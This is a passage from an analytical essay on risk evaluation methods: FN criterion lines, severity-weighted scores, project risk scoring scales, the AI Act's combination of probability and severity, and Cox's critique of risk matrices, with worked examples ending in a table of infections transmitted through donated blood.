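Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that judging a risk by its position relative to an FN limit line is inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023) set out the argument step by step in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*.

A system is tolerable only if its whole curve lies on or below the line. The largest ratio of the curve's height to the line's height measures how intolerable the system is, with 1 meaning just tolerable. Both the verdict and this measure depend only on the point where that ratio is largest.

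For example, suppose the line is 1/*N*, set high to keep the arithmetic simple. A system with one accident every ten years that always kills ten people has a curve that just touches the line, and it kills one person a year on average. A system whose curve follows the line from 1 to 100 deaths kills about 5.2 people a year on average, yet the measure is exactly 1 for both.

The inconsistency appears when two systems are combined. System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing ten people, and System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Both are just tolerable under the line 1/*N*. The limit for the two together should be the sum of their limits, 2/*N*. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill ten or more people, where the limit is 0.2, and 0.01 that kill 100 or more, where the limit is 0.02. The combination is therefore well below its limit, although each system is at its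 own.

| | Deaths per year | Position relative to the line |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| System 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 2 | 0.55 |

The pair is now at only 55% of the limit, although the plants haven't changed. An operator who reported the two plants as one installation could nearly double the frequency of accidents at both before reaching the limit. Expected deaths don't have this problem, because the figure for the pair is the sum of the figures for each plant.

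Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility instead. An advocate of severity weighting can accept this without giving up the exponent, because the sum of frequency × *N*² over all accident sizes is an expected disutility. It gives 10 for System 1, 100 for System 2 and 110 for both together. The objection therefore applies to using a line as a pass mark, not to a severity-weighted score with an exponent of 2. Such a score still accepts 1,000 deaths to avoid 100, however.

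Regulators can also defend a line as a way to decide which sites deserve a closer look, which is roughly how the Dutch use theirs. That defence only works if they remember what counts as one site. Schaerlaekens (2025), in *Can the theory of risk evaluation and management be applied to land-use*, describes how analysts applied the Dutch industrial line to the whole of Schiphol airport and concluded that the airport exceeded it. Schaerlaekens, who works for the Flemish government, objects that larger activities have larger total risks and bring larger benefits. He argues that Flanders made the reverse mistake when it applied its criterion for major chemical sites to car filling stations and wind turbines.

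### An exponent estimated from judgments

If the exponent is supposed to reflect how people feel about large losses, an experiment can estimate it. Luce and Weber (1986), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Conjoint, Expected Risk*, did this for perceived risk. They assumed that the perceived risk of a mixture of gambles is the probability-weighted average of the gambles' risks, and that changing the stakes from cents to dollars doesn't reorder gambles in which every outcome is a loss. Much as in the derivation of *l* × *s*ᵃ, these assumptions lead to a power of the loss. With gains left out and the risk of losing nothing set to zero, their formula comes down to:

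perceived risk = *l* × (A + B × *s*ᵏ)

*A* is the amount that any loss contributes, regardless of its size, and *k* is the severity exponent. The full formula has similar terms for gains, with their own exponent.

The data came from an earlier experiment by Weber, in which ten students rated the riskiness of 30 gambles on four occasions by marking points on a line. The formula explained between 45% and 82% of the variation in a student's ratings, compared with 34% to 72% for an older measure based only on each gamble's average and variance, and it did better for all ten students. Some of the difference is because the formula had six adjustable constants and the older measure had two. Still, the formula fit the ratings about as well as the students' consistency with their earlier ratings allowed.

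The fitted exponents for losses ranged from 0.15 to 0.50. At an exponent of 0.25, a loss has to be 16 times as large to count twice as much. These students gave large losses much less weight than the product rule does, and far less than the quadratic form does. Variance also describes perceived risk poorly. In earlier experiments, people's judgments of risk changed when the average and variance of the gambles stayed the same and only the lopsidedness of the outcomes changed.

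No outcome in the experiment was larger than $8.40, and Luce and Weber warned against taking the small exponents seriously before someone had tested a much wider range of money. Losing $8 does not ruin a student, so the experiment cannot rule out a steep rise in disutility for losses that change a person's life. The students' ratings of risk also differed from their preferences among the same gambles, so an exponent that fits how risky something feels may not be the right one for deciding what to do about it. But the result still weakens the claim that squaring severity reproduces human intuition.

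### Emphasis hidden in the scale

A team can give severity extra weight without an exponent, simply by choosing the numbers for its scale. Hillson (2019), in *Scoring Schemes for Prioritising Project Risks*, explains a scheme that several leading project-management guides use:

| Rating | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
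| Impact score | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The score is the product of probability and impact. A near-certain risk with a trivial impact gets 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and an unlikely disaster gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Hillson, a consultant who helped develop the scheme in the mid-1990s, writes that the developers made the impact scale non-linear because impact matters more than probability. They tried several alternatives and chose to double the value at each step because doubling was simple and workable. He adds that nothing requires doubling and that multiplying by three or ten would be equally possible.

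The extra weight the scale gives severity depends on what the five levels stand for. If each impact level stands for twice the cost of the one below, such as €50,000, €100,000 and €200,000, the impact scores are proportional to cost and severity gets no extra weight. If each level stands for ten times the cost of the one below, a tenfold rise in cost doubles the score, so the effective exponent is about 0.3 and the scale underweights severity.

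The scheme works as the consultants intended if the severity levels are evenly spaced, like the probability scores. Severity then rises in proportion to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and its effective exponent rises from about 0.6 between the two lowest levels to 1.4 and 2.1 in the middle and 2.8 between the two highest. The scheme therefore gives severity more weight than the quadratic form does for the most severe risks, but less than the product rule does for the least severe.

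Hillson lists as an advantage that no two of the 25 combinations have the same score. The probability scores are odd numbers of tenths and the impact scores differ only by doublings, so no product can occur twice. Nobody has to resolve ties, as they would with the 1-to-5 grid. But the scheme can also separate risks with little reason. A medium-probability, low-impact risk scores 0.050 and a very likely, very low-impact one scores 0.045, though five broad ratings are hardly precise enough to justify that difference.

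### Severity first

As the exponent rises, likelihood matters less. The break-even exponent between a severe risk and a milder one is finite unless the severe risk is impossible, so a large enough exponent sorts any list by severity. For the four invented risks, an exponent of 2.71 is enough. A severity-first rule applies this limit directly, either by sorting on severity or by using it as a screen before anyone looks at likelihood.

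The car industry moved partway toward giving severity extra weight in 2019, when its American and German trade associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook for failure mode and effects analysis. The handbook replaced the risk priority number with a table called Action Priority, which engineers use to convert ratings for severity, occurrence and detection into a high, medium or low priority. Severity carries the most weight, followed by occurrence and then detection.

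The table takes occurrence and detection into account as well as severity, despite its reputation for sorting by severity. The safety hazard and the fit-and-finish flaw that Wheeler found tied at 360 both get a high priority because both occur so often. A failure with the maximum severity of 10 gets a low priority if its occurrence rating is 3 and its detection rating is 4. Like an exponent, the table makes the likelihood an engineer may tolerate depend on severity, but the handbook's writers could set each entry individually.

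In EU law, the dispute is over what the AI Act means by the "combination" of probability and severity. Besides expected loss and rules that put probability or severity first, Gasiola and colleagues describe a balancing analysis. A regulator would weigh the expected risk of an unregulated system against the benefits of its purpose, and then weigh the risk reduction from regulation against the cost to companies and authorities. It would choose the lowest risk class that keeps the remaining risk acceptable. They conclude that the Act fits this balancing together with a severity-first approach.

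The first argument for this conclusion is that the Act bans some practices regardless of probability, even though a very severe harm with a tiny probability has a small expected loss. The main example is the police's use of real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places. The second argument is that the list of high-risk uses covers only those with severe potential effects. Probability matters only afterwards, when a provider can have its system taken out of the high-risk class if the actual risk is low.

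The facial-recognition example is weaker than it looks. Live facial recognition interferes with the privacy of everyone who walks past the camera, so the probability of that harm is close to 1 whenever the system is running. A legislator who multiplied probability by severity could also have banned it. The Act's treatment of high-risk uses is better evidence, since it starts with the kind of use and turns to the circumstances later. The exceptions to the bans, such as the one for emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons, depend more on a system's purpose than on probability or severity, which fits the balancing part of the argument.

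Gasiola and colleagues also worry about "risk hacking", in which providers and deployers pick whichever interpretation of probability puts their system in a lower class. A company that estimates probability only from observed frequencies gets zero if it has never recorded a harm, and collecting less data makes that result more likely. A probability of zero makes the product zero too, however severe the harm. They suggest requiring estimates under more than one interpretation, and mention that a cautious assessor could use the upper end of the plausible range of probabilities.

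Using the upper end of the plausible range for the harm rate would reverse the incentive. If a system has caused no harm in *n* independent interactions, the highest plausible harm rate at the usual 95% level is about 3/*n*. That is 3% after 100 interactions and 0.003% after 100,000, so a company would have to collect more data to get a lower score.

Looking at severity first also leaves a company with less to gain from a low probability estimate. But severity is hard to measure for rights such as privacy or free expression, which have no natural unit, so a company may describe the harm more narrowly instead.

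### What happens when the probability is negligible

The product rule ranks a 10% chance per year of a fire that kills 100 people above a one-in-a-billion chance per year of a disaster that kills a billion, because the fire's expected deaths are 10 a year and the disaster's are 1. The quadratic form, which squares severity, reverses the ranking by scoring the fire 1,000 and the disaster one billion. Likelihood then has almost no influence on the comparison, since the disaster's estimated probability would have to be a million times too high for the two scores to be equal. Nobody can estimate such a small probability to within a factor of a million.

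A strict severity-first sort puts any disaster somebody can describe at the top of the list, unless its probability is exactly zero, and somebody can always describe a worse one. Hillson's scale has a milder version of the same problem. It scores every probability below 20% as 0.1, so a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance gets an overall score of 0.08, the same as one with a 15% chance, and ranks above every risk with a very low impact.

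Flanders applies a rule of this kind to major chemical sites. According to Schaerlaekens, its limit line stops at about 1,000 casualties, and an installation where a deadlier accident is possible fails, however unlikely that accident is. Critics find it illogical to combine a probability curve with a limit that ignores probability. They also complain that the rule gives companies no credit for making an accident less likely. A company that made its worst accident a thousand times rarer would still fail, but it could pass by making that accident less deadly.

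Schaerlaekens defends the cap with three rules from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. In order of priority, they are to dismiss extremely remote possibilities, to avoid catastrophes, and to minimise the expected loss of life. Because the first rule takes priority, the cap applies only to realistic accidents. The question is then which scenarios a safety study may leave out, and Schaerlaekens wants authorities to publish that list. Gasiola and colleagues give low probability less weight under the AI Act. In their view, a very low probability may move a system from the prohibited class to the high-risk class, where it would still have to meet strict requirements. The Action Priority table goes further, giving a low priority to any failure with the lowest occurrence rating, whatever its severity.

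A cut-off for remote possibilities solves the problem of imaginary disasters, but priorities then depend heavily on where it is set. If an authority ignores everything below one in 100 million a year, a catastrophe just above that limit takes priority over all ordinary risks, while one just below it is ignored. There is also no agreed limit. Schaerlaekens cites proposals for a negligible individual risk of death ranging from one in 10,000 to one in a billion a year.

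Splitting a scenario by cause can also bring each part under the cut-off, just as it can bring parts of a risk under a score threshold. The authority can prevent this by applying the cut-off to the total probability of all accidents above a given severity.

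## Turning scores into a risk matrix

A risk matrix divides the likelihood and severity scales into bands, usually three to five each, so that every risk falls into one cell of a grid. The cell's colour replaces the score. In the oil and gas industry, green usually means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible" and red means that the company has to reduce the risk, according to *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of a conference paper in the industry journal JPT.

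Matrices usually have severity along the bottom and likelihood up the side. The colours should change along the scoring rule's equal-risk lines, but those lines slope down, while the borders between cells are vertical or horizontal. As a result, some cells contain risks that are larger than the smallest risks in a cell of a higher colour. An exact fit is possible only if the rule depends on one scale at a time. Sorting by severity alone, for example, gives vertical equal-risk lines.

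*Risk matrices* (Pickering, 2010) gives an example from a five-by-five grid for workplace hazards. The grid rates a risk with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.5 as medium, and one with a likelihood of 0.05 and a severity of 0.65 as high. The product reverses that order, with 0.05 for the medium risk and 0.03 for the high one. The quadratic form also ranks the medium risk first, though only narrowly (0.025 against 0.021). The average matches the grid's order, with 0.35 for the high risk and 0.30 for the medium one, so a team that uses the average would see nothing wrong with the grid.

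The thresholds between colours are a separate choice. Pickering first called a product below one third low and a product above two thirds high. This made only three of the 25 cells high and 19 low, because about 70% of the area of an evenly divided grid has a product below one third and only 6% has a product above two thirds. Moving the thresholds to 0.1 and 0.4 spread the colours more evenly, but an even spread doesn't show that a risk of 0.1 is tolerable.

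### Cox's three requirements

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out what a grid must look like if its colours are to agree with the product of likelihood and severity. As Eight to Late explains them, the three requirements are:

1. **Weak consistency.** Every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
2. **Betweenness.** An upward-sloping line from a green cell to a red one must pass through a cell of some other colour. A tiny increase in both likelihood and severity then can't turn a green risk red.
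3. **Consistent colouring.** Equal risks get the same colour, at least at the extremes. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in green cells, and the reverse holds for green. A cell may have an intermediate colour only if it lies between red and green cells or contains risks of both sizes.

Widely used grids fail even these modest requirements. The US military standard MIL-STD-882C, whose grid Krisper reproduces, rates a hazard of occasional likelihood and critical severity as high risk, and one of remote likelihood and marginal severity as low risk. The two cells touch at a corner, so a small rise in both likelihood and severity can move a hazard near that corner from low to high.

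### Two lemmas

Cox's first lemma is that a red cell can't share an edge with a green one if the matrix is weakly consistent. Suppose a green cell lies directly to the left of a red one. The equal-risk line through the middle of their shared edge slopes down from left to right, so the green cell contains points just above the line and the red cell contains points just below it. These green points have a larger risk than the red ones, which contradicts weak consistency. The same argument works when one cell lies above the other.

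For example, suppose the edge between red and green is at a severity of 0.5. A risk with a likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 0.49 is on the green side, and one with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.51 is on the red side. Their products are 0.44 and 0.31, so the green risk has the higher score. Any grid with red and green cells therefore needs at least a third colour to separate them.

The second lemma is that if the bottom-left cell is green, no cell in the left column or the bottom row can be red. Under the product rule, an equal-risk line for a very small risk is a hyperbola that passes through the bottom-left cell and approaches both axes without touching them, so it runs through every cell in that column and row. If one of those cells were red, it would contain points below the line, which have a lower risk than the points above the line in the green cell.

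### One colouring for small grids

Cox proved from the three requirements that all cells in the left column and the bottom row must be green, and that no cell in the second column or the second row from the bottom can be red. These rules allow only one colouring for a grid with three colours and three or four bands on each axis. The top right cell is red in a three-by-three grid, and the four cells in the top right corner are red in a four-by-four grid. The other cells outside the green column and row are yellow.

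The three-by-three case is easy to check. With each axis divided into equal thirds, the products in each cell cover these ranges:

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to 0.33 | Severity 0.33 to 0.67 | Severity 0.67 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 to 1 | 0 to 0.33, green | 0.22 to 0.67, yellow | 0.44 to 1, red |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 0 to 0.22, green | 0.11 to 0.44, yellow | 0.22 to 0.67, yellow |
| 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.11, green | 0 to 0.22, green | 0 to 0.33, green |

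The cells along the left and bottom edges all contain products near zero and none as high as the red cell's minimum of 0.44, so consistent colouring makes them green. The two cells next to the red one contain products as high as some red risks and as low as some green ones, so they are yellow. The middle cell touches the red one at a corner. If it were green, a line through that corner could pass directly from green to red, so betweenness makes it yellow.

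This grid can rank a rare disaster below a much milder harm. A 33% chance of the worst possible harm is green, with a product of 0.33, while a 34% chance of a harm with a severity of 0.34 is yellow, with a product of 0.12. The requirements guarantee the correct order only between red and green.

Few pairs of risks have that guarantee. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs. Pickering quotes Cox's calculation for a five-by-five grid with three red cells and 17 green ones. The chance that the first risk drawn is red and the second green is 3/25 × 17/25 = 0.082, and counting both orders doubles it to about 16%. Pickering's inference that the grid fails to rank two risks correctly over 90% of the time overstates the failure rate, because a coin toss settles half of the ties correctly and a red risk is usually larger than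 a yellow one even when nothing guarantees it.

### What depends on the rule

Cox assumed the product rule, but the first lemma requires only that equal-risk lines slope down, which they do under all three rules. Of the two risks on either side of the edge at 0.5, the green one is larger under both the average (0.70 against 0.56) and the quadratic rule (0.22 against 0.16).

The proof of the second lemma relies on a line that slopes downward and never reaches the axes, but the averaging rule's straight lines do reach them. The table shows the scores in three cells of the grid of equal thirds.

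| Rule | Lowest cell | Rare but catastrophic corner | Top right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 |
| Product | 0 to 0.11 | 0 to 0.33 | 0.44 to 1 |
| Quadratic form | 0 to 0.04 | 0 to 0.33 | 0.30 to 1 |

Under the average, every point in the catastrophic corner scores at least as high as every point in the lowest cell, so weak consistency allows the catastrophic corner to be red. The middle cell and the frequent but trivial corner have the same range of averages as the catastrophic corner, so consistent colouring requires them to be red too. But the middle cell touches the green lowest cell at a single point, so making it red breaks betweenness. A designer who uses the average can therefore colour the catastrophic corner red only by giving up one of Cox's other requirements.

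Under both the product and the quadratic form, the corner for rare catastrophes contains scores close to zero, so it can't be red. The product rule colours it green, but the quadratic form makes it yellow. With severity squared, a 33% chance of the worst harm scores 0.33, which is more than the lowest score in the red cell, 0.30, so a green corner would contain risks larger than some red ones. Cox's single colouring for this grid therefore applies to the product rule but not to the quadratic form.

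A US Army grid in Wall (2011), *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, also has a yellow corner, for a different reason. It rates likelihood from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 4, and its printed scores are averages weighted 0.4 for likelihood and 0.6 for severity. An almost certain, negligible harm gets 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, while a catastrophe that almost never happens gets 2.8 and is yellow. Wall describes the scores as products of the weighted ratings, but in a product the weights would multiply every cell by 0.24 and would not change the cells' order. If the Army multiplied the ratings, the rare catastrophe would score 4, the same as a highly likely negligible harm and an unlikely marginal one, which are both green.

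### Logarithmic axes

Evenly divided axes rarely suit real lists of hazards. If severity runs from 0 to €1 million in three equal bands, losses of €1,000 and €300,000 fall into the same column. In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) proposed logarithmic axes because they better separate hazards whose risks differ enormously.

A logarithmic axis has no zero, so it needs a lower limit, and the second lemma no longer applies. Suppose the likelihood bands are 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10% and 10% to 100% a year, and the severity bands are €1,000 to €10,000, €10,000 to €100,000 and €100,000 to €1 million. Expected losses then run from €1 to €100 a year in the lowest cell and from €100 to €10,000 in the rare but catastrophic corner. Weak consistency now allows that corner to be red under the product rule. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the product rule on this grid behaves like the average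 on a grid of equal thirds. The frequent but trivial corner therefore also runs from €100 to €10,000, and the product rule must give both corners the same colour.

Under the quadratic form, scores run from 1,000 to 1 million in the lowest cell, from 100,000 to 100 million in the frequent but trivial corner, and from 10 million to 10 billion in the catastrophic corner. Of the two corners, only the catastrophic one lies entirely above the lowest cell, so only it may be red.

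All this holds only if the grid excludes likelihoods below some minimum. If the bottom row means "less than 1%" instead of "0.1% to 1%", it includes probabilities close to zero again, and the second lemma applies. The UK's national register had such a row when Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) used it as a model in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*. Its likelihood bands rose in fivefold steps, but the lowest was "less than 0.2%".

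### Worse than random

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than tossing a coin. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the construction. A two-by-two grid divides both scales into low and high. Risks with two high ratings are high, risks with two low ratings are low, and mixed ones are medium. Let the division be at 0.5, and suppose that severe harms are rarer, so that:

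likelihood = 0.75 − severity

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Rating on the grid | Product | Average | Quadratic form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, mild | 0.65 | 0.10 | medium | 0.065 | 0.375 | 0.007 |
| Intermediate | 0.40 | 0.35 | low | 0.140 | 0.375 | 0.049 |
| Rare, severe | 0.15 | 0.60 | medium | 0.090 | 0.375 | 0.054 |

The same reversal occurs all along the line. Risks with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are rated low, and their products lie between 0.125 and 0.141. Every medium risk has a product below 0.125. So whenever the grid gives two of these risks different ratings, it rates the smaller one higher. If severity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.75, two randomly chosen risks get different ratings 44% of the time, and the grid always ranks them wrongly. The other 56% of the time they get the same rating, and choosing between them by coin toss is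 right half the time. The overall success rate is therefore 28%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin every time. The grid also reverses the order when likelihood and severity add up to any other total between 0.5 and 1.

The average gives every risk on the line the same score, 0.375. A team that averages would see no error in the order, but it would see two colours for risks it considers equal. Under the quadratic form, the grid still wrongly puts every frequent, mild risk above every low one, but it is right to rate some of the rare, severe risks higher.

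Likelihood and severity are unlikely to follow a perfectly straight line in practice, but it is common for more severe hazards to be rarer. Vatanpour and colleagues, who tested Cox's claim on infections in donated blood, expect this pattern on many if not most lists of hazards because safety work has already made the most serious ones rare.

Krisper retells another of Cox's examples, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce (28 grams) five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under MIL-STD-882C, both arguably count as "frequent". An ounce is a negligible hazard, so the first leak gets a medium rating, while ten pounds is marginal or even critical, so the second gets a high one. But the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

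The frequency scale causes the error, because its top band gives 840 spills a week the same score as one. The larger spill is 160 times as big and 840 times rarer, so a severity-weighted rule agrees with the grid only if its exponent on severity is above ln 840 / ln 160, or about 1.33. The quadratic form puts the weekly spill first by a wide margin. That order would make sense if ten pounds at once could reach a river and an ounce could not. If the harm depends on the total amount of fuel in the soil, the product ranks the spills correctly and the grid does not.

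### Thirty oil-industry papers

The top band of a severity scale has the same weakness. JPT describes a scheme in which every loss above $20 million is "catastrophic" and scores 6. A loss just over $20 million therefore gets the same score as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo blowout. Giving very different risks the same rating is called range compression. Grouping scores into colours compresses the range further. In the blood-infection grid of Vatanpour and colleagues, the largest risk in the green cells was a thousand times the smallest.

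JPT summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and got 527 results. They removed 120 papers from before 2000, kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as best practice and showed one in use, and dropped those that repeated an example, which left 30. Most of these papers had matrices with inconsistent colours, such as red cells with less risk than some yellow ones. The reviewers found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions.

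They also reported three flaws that nobody had described before, one of which is that reversing the scale can change the ranking. A higher number meant a worse risk in 25 of the 30 papers, and a lower number did in the other five. *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Oil IT Journal's report on a talk by Bratvold, describes a drilling example in which severe losses ranked ahead of blowout prevention until the team reversed the scale.

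Multiplying likelihood by severity can rank two risks differently depending on whether 5 or 1 is the worst rating. In an invented example where 5 is worst, one risk is rated 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and another is rated 3 for both. Their products are 5 and 9, so the second risk ranks first. If 1 is worst instead, the first risk's ratings become 1 and 5, and the second's stay at 3. The products are still 5 and 9, but the lower number is now more urgent, so the first risk ranks first. Averaging avoids this problem because reversing the scale also reverses the order of the averages, so the ranking of the risks stays the same.

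Another flaw is that the ranking depends on where the bands begin and end. The reviewers kept the lowest bands fixed and changed the width of the others with a single multiplier. The priorities shifted with the multiplier, except when they scored consequences in ascending order. For example, suppose risk F has a likelihood rating of 3 and would cost $90,000, and risk G has a likelihood rating of 2 and would cost $110,000. If the second severity band starts at $100,000, F scores 3 × 1 = 3 and G scores 2 × 2 = 4, so G ranks first. If it starts at $120,000, G scores 2 × 1 = 2 and F ranks first.

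The third flaw is visual distortion, which the "lie factor" measures by comparing the size of a difference in a graphic with its size in the data. On a matrix with equal columns, the band from $100,000 to $250,000 takes up as much space as the band from $5 million to $20 million, which is a hundred times as wide in money. A logarithmic graph also distorts distances, but it uses the same formula throughout, while a matrix can distort them differently in every column. None of the 30 papers gave enough figures for the reviewers to calculate the factor.

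*The risk of using risk matrices* (2013), a master's thesis on the same 30 papers, concludes that the problems are inherent in the structure of matrices and recommends decision analysis instead. That conclusion is too strong for the reversed scale, a problem that comes from multiplying ranks. A designer can avoid rank scores by colouring each cell according to the expected losses inside it. Bands that each span the same factor would also reduce the visual distortion. The dependence on band limits is harder to fix, because some risks will always lie close to a border between cells.

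### How people read matrices

Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments on whether people can use a matrix to compare risks. The 2,699 participants were from the UK, and few had experience with matrices. In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw hypothetical flood risks in a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short text. They then answered eight simple questions, such as which risk was more likely, and 18 harder ones that required them to understand that each step on the scale was larger than the last.

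Most people could answer the simple questions. On the harder ones, the average scores were 7.6 out of 18 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for square cells, 7.75 for growing cells and 7.2 for the text. Only the scores for growing cells were significantly higher than those for the text, and the difference was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, compared two ways of numbering levels that each stood for five times as much as the one below. People averaged 7.6 out of 18 with the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 10.4 with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The improvement remained when the researchers excluded the questions about how many times larger one risk was than another, which people could answer by reading the labels. A cut from the fifth level to the fourth and one from the second to the first both look like a single step on the scale from 1 to 5, but they are cuts of 500 and 4 on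 the other scale.

This was by far the largest effect in either experiment, and it takes a designer no extra work. The new labels, unlike the old ones, also multiply to give a number proportional to the expected harm. People still got more than 40% of the harder comparisons wrong.

The participants also chose between lowering a flood risk by one level of likelihood and lowering it by one level of impact, at the same cost. In the first experiment they chose to cut impact only about 55% of the time, and the design of the matrix made no difference. If each step divides the risk by five, both options get the same score under the product rule, while cutting impact always gets the lower score under the quadratic form.

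Colour can also distort choices. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the experiments, reports that people were biased towards actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. So a team that wants to report progress has a reason to work on risks just above a colour border and neglect those in the middle of a red area.

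People also make predictable errors when they place risks on the grid. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, found in industry data that people rated likelihoods too close to the middle of the scale and consequences too high. Both errors push a rare, serious risk towards the red corner, and changing the grid's colours cannot correct them.

### A coherent grid for weather warnings

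Some weather services use risk matrices to decide when to warn the public. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology propose rules that stop the warning level from falling when a hazard becomes more likely or more severe. Their example is heavy rain in Sydney, with severity categories of more than 100, 150 and 200 millimetres in 24 hours. Likelihood is "unlikely" below 10%, "possible" from 10%, "likely" from 40% and "very likely" from 70%.

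For the storm, the forecaster separately judges the likelihood of each severity category, which marks one cell in each column. The service then issues the highest warning level among those cells. In effect, the forecaster reads a few points off a curve like Kaplan and Garrick's, which gives the chance of at least a given amount of damage.

The categories have to be nested, so that "more than 100 millimetres" includes the more extreme outcomes. Taggart and Wilke show what goes wrong with separate categories. Suppose one forecast gives 9% each to moderate, severe and extreme rain. All three are "unlikely", so there is no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. Another forecast gives 11% to moderate rain and 0% to the other two, which triggers a yellow warning. With nested categories, the first forecast would also lead to a warning.

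The left column and bottom row of the grid never produce a warning, as in Cox's theorem, but here the reason is practical. The probability of a disaster is always at least "unlikely", so a yellow cell in the bottom row would mean a permanent warning. The UK Met Office's published matrix has yellow cells there, but in practice the Met Office requires some minimum likelihood before it warns. Because the bottom row never produces a warning, a 9% chance of more than 200 millimetres of rain doesn't trigger one by itself, and if the chance of more than 100 millimetres is also below 10%, there is no warning at all. A service that finds this unacceptable has to lower the 10% limit.

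Taggart and Wilke also provide a scoring method that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. A weather service can use it to check its warnings against the weather that followed, which few owners of a risk matrix can do. The method needs well-defined categories and frequent outcomes, which a company's register of rare accidents lacks.

### The case for matrices

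Defenders of matrices usually accept Cox's mathematics. Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, agrees with the main criticisms but values the matrix mostly for the discussion it prompts, which can be more useful than the rating itself. A matrix also keeps a workshop on track and shows many risks on one page. Talbot, who helped build a software platform for drawing matrices, adds that it hardly matters whether a risk ranks third or fourth if it will get attention anyway. Risk managers who use a matrix are still responsible for deciding how to allocate money.

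Talbot also objects that critics study poorly defined matrices in isolation, which doesn't reflect how people use them. A good workshop starts with a precise statement of the risk. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean espionage by a competitor or a briefcase stolen from a car, and a single rating can't cover both. Talbot wants clear definitions of the likelihood and severity levels, and an estimate of costs and benefits before anyone chooses a remedy.

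Better definitions would reduce disagreement between raters, but they would not help with Cox's two-by-two example, in which every likelihood and severity is exact. Talbot also claims that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of random pairs. That is true of coarse categories, but two numerical estimates of expected loss can always be ranked, however uncertain the order may be. Talbot's own grid adds the two ratings, and Talbot says that multiplying them would produce the same results in practice. However, adding ranks (5, 1) above (2, 3), while multiplying ranks it below.

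Talbot's example of a leaking pipe is a better argument for using a risk matrix. A workshop first rates the risk of someone slipping on the wet kitchen floor as very low. It then checks the incident records, finds more than seven cases in ten years, considers the wider consequences and raises the rating to low. The change in colour barely affects the decision, since calling a plumber is cheap at any rating, but discussing the rating led the group to check the records.

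Others use the matrix as a filter. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends it early in a project as a "coarse sift", so that engineers can analyse the most significant safety issues in more detail. This is sensible if the sift rarely discards anything important, but it is hardest to trust when severe risks are rare, which is where it fails in Cox's example. An engineer who follows Cox's colouring on evenly divided axes would set aside a one-in-three chance of the worst possible harm, so the green cells need checking again, at least in the column for the most severe harms.

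## Checking the ranking on real data: twelve infections in donated blood

Most of the examples so far used invented numbers. Vatanpour and colleagues wanted to know whether Cox's warning, that a matrix can rank risks worse than a coin toss when severe harms are rarer, matters for hazards with recorded frequencies. They chose blood transfusion because, after patients caught HIV and hepatitis C from donated blood, there had been a concerted effort to estimate how often blood carries each pathogen. They had also considered drinking water, but little of its monitoring data gives direct evidence of illness, and outbreaks are rare in rich countries.

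The frequencies come from Canadian public-health reports covering 1987 to 1996, while the severities are judgements. The team placed each infection in one of five severity categories adapted from Britain's National Health Service, from minimal injury up to death or irreversible harm, and gave the categories the values 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They used tenfold steps because the frequencies span about six orders of magnitude. With these values, a death counts exactly 1,000 times as much as a minor illness that adds one to three days in hospital, though nothing in the category definitions implies that ratio.

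The study used only the product, and the table adds the other rules. The average, as Brayé and colleagues define it, needs a severity between 0 and 1, so the last two columns use severity divided by 100,000 (the largest value on the list) and by 1,000,000.

| Infection | Frequency | Severity | Product | Quadratic form | Average, ÷100,000 | Average, ÷1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein-Barr virus | 0.9 | 100 | 90 (1st) | 9,000 (3rd) | 3rd | 1st |
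| Cytomegalovirus | 0.4 | 100 | 40 (2nd) | 4,000 (4th) | 4th | 2nd |
| TT virus | 0.3 | 10 | 3 (3rd) | 30 (7th) | 5th | 3rd |
| SEN virus | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 (4th) | 2 (10th) | 8th | 6th |
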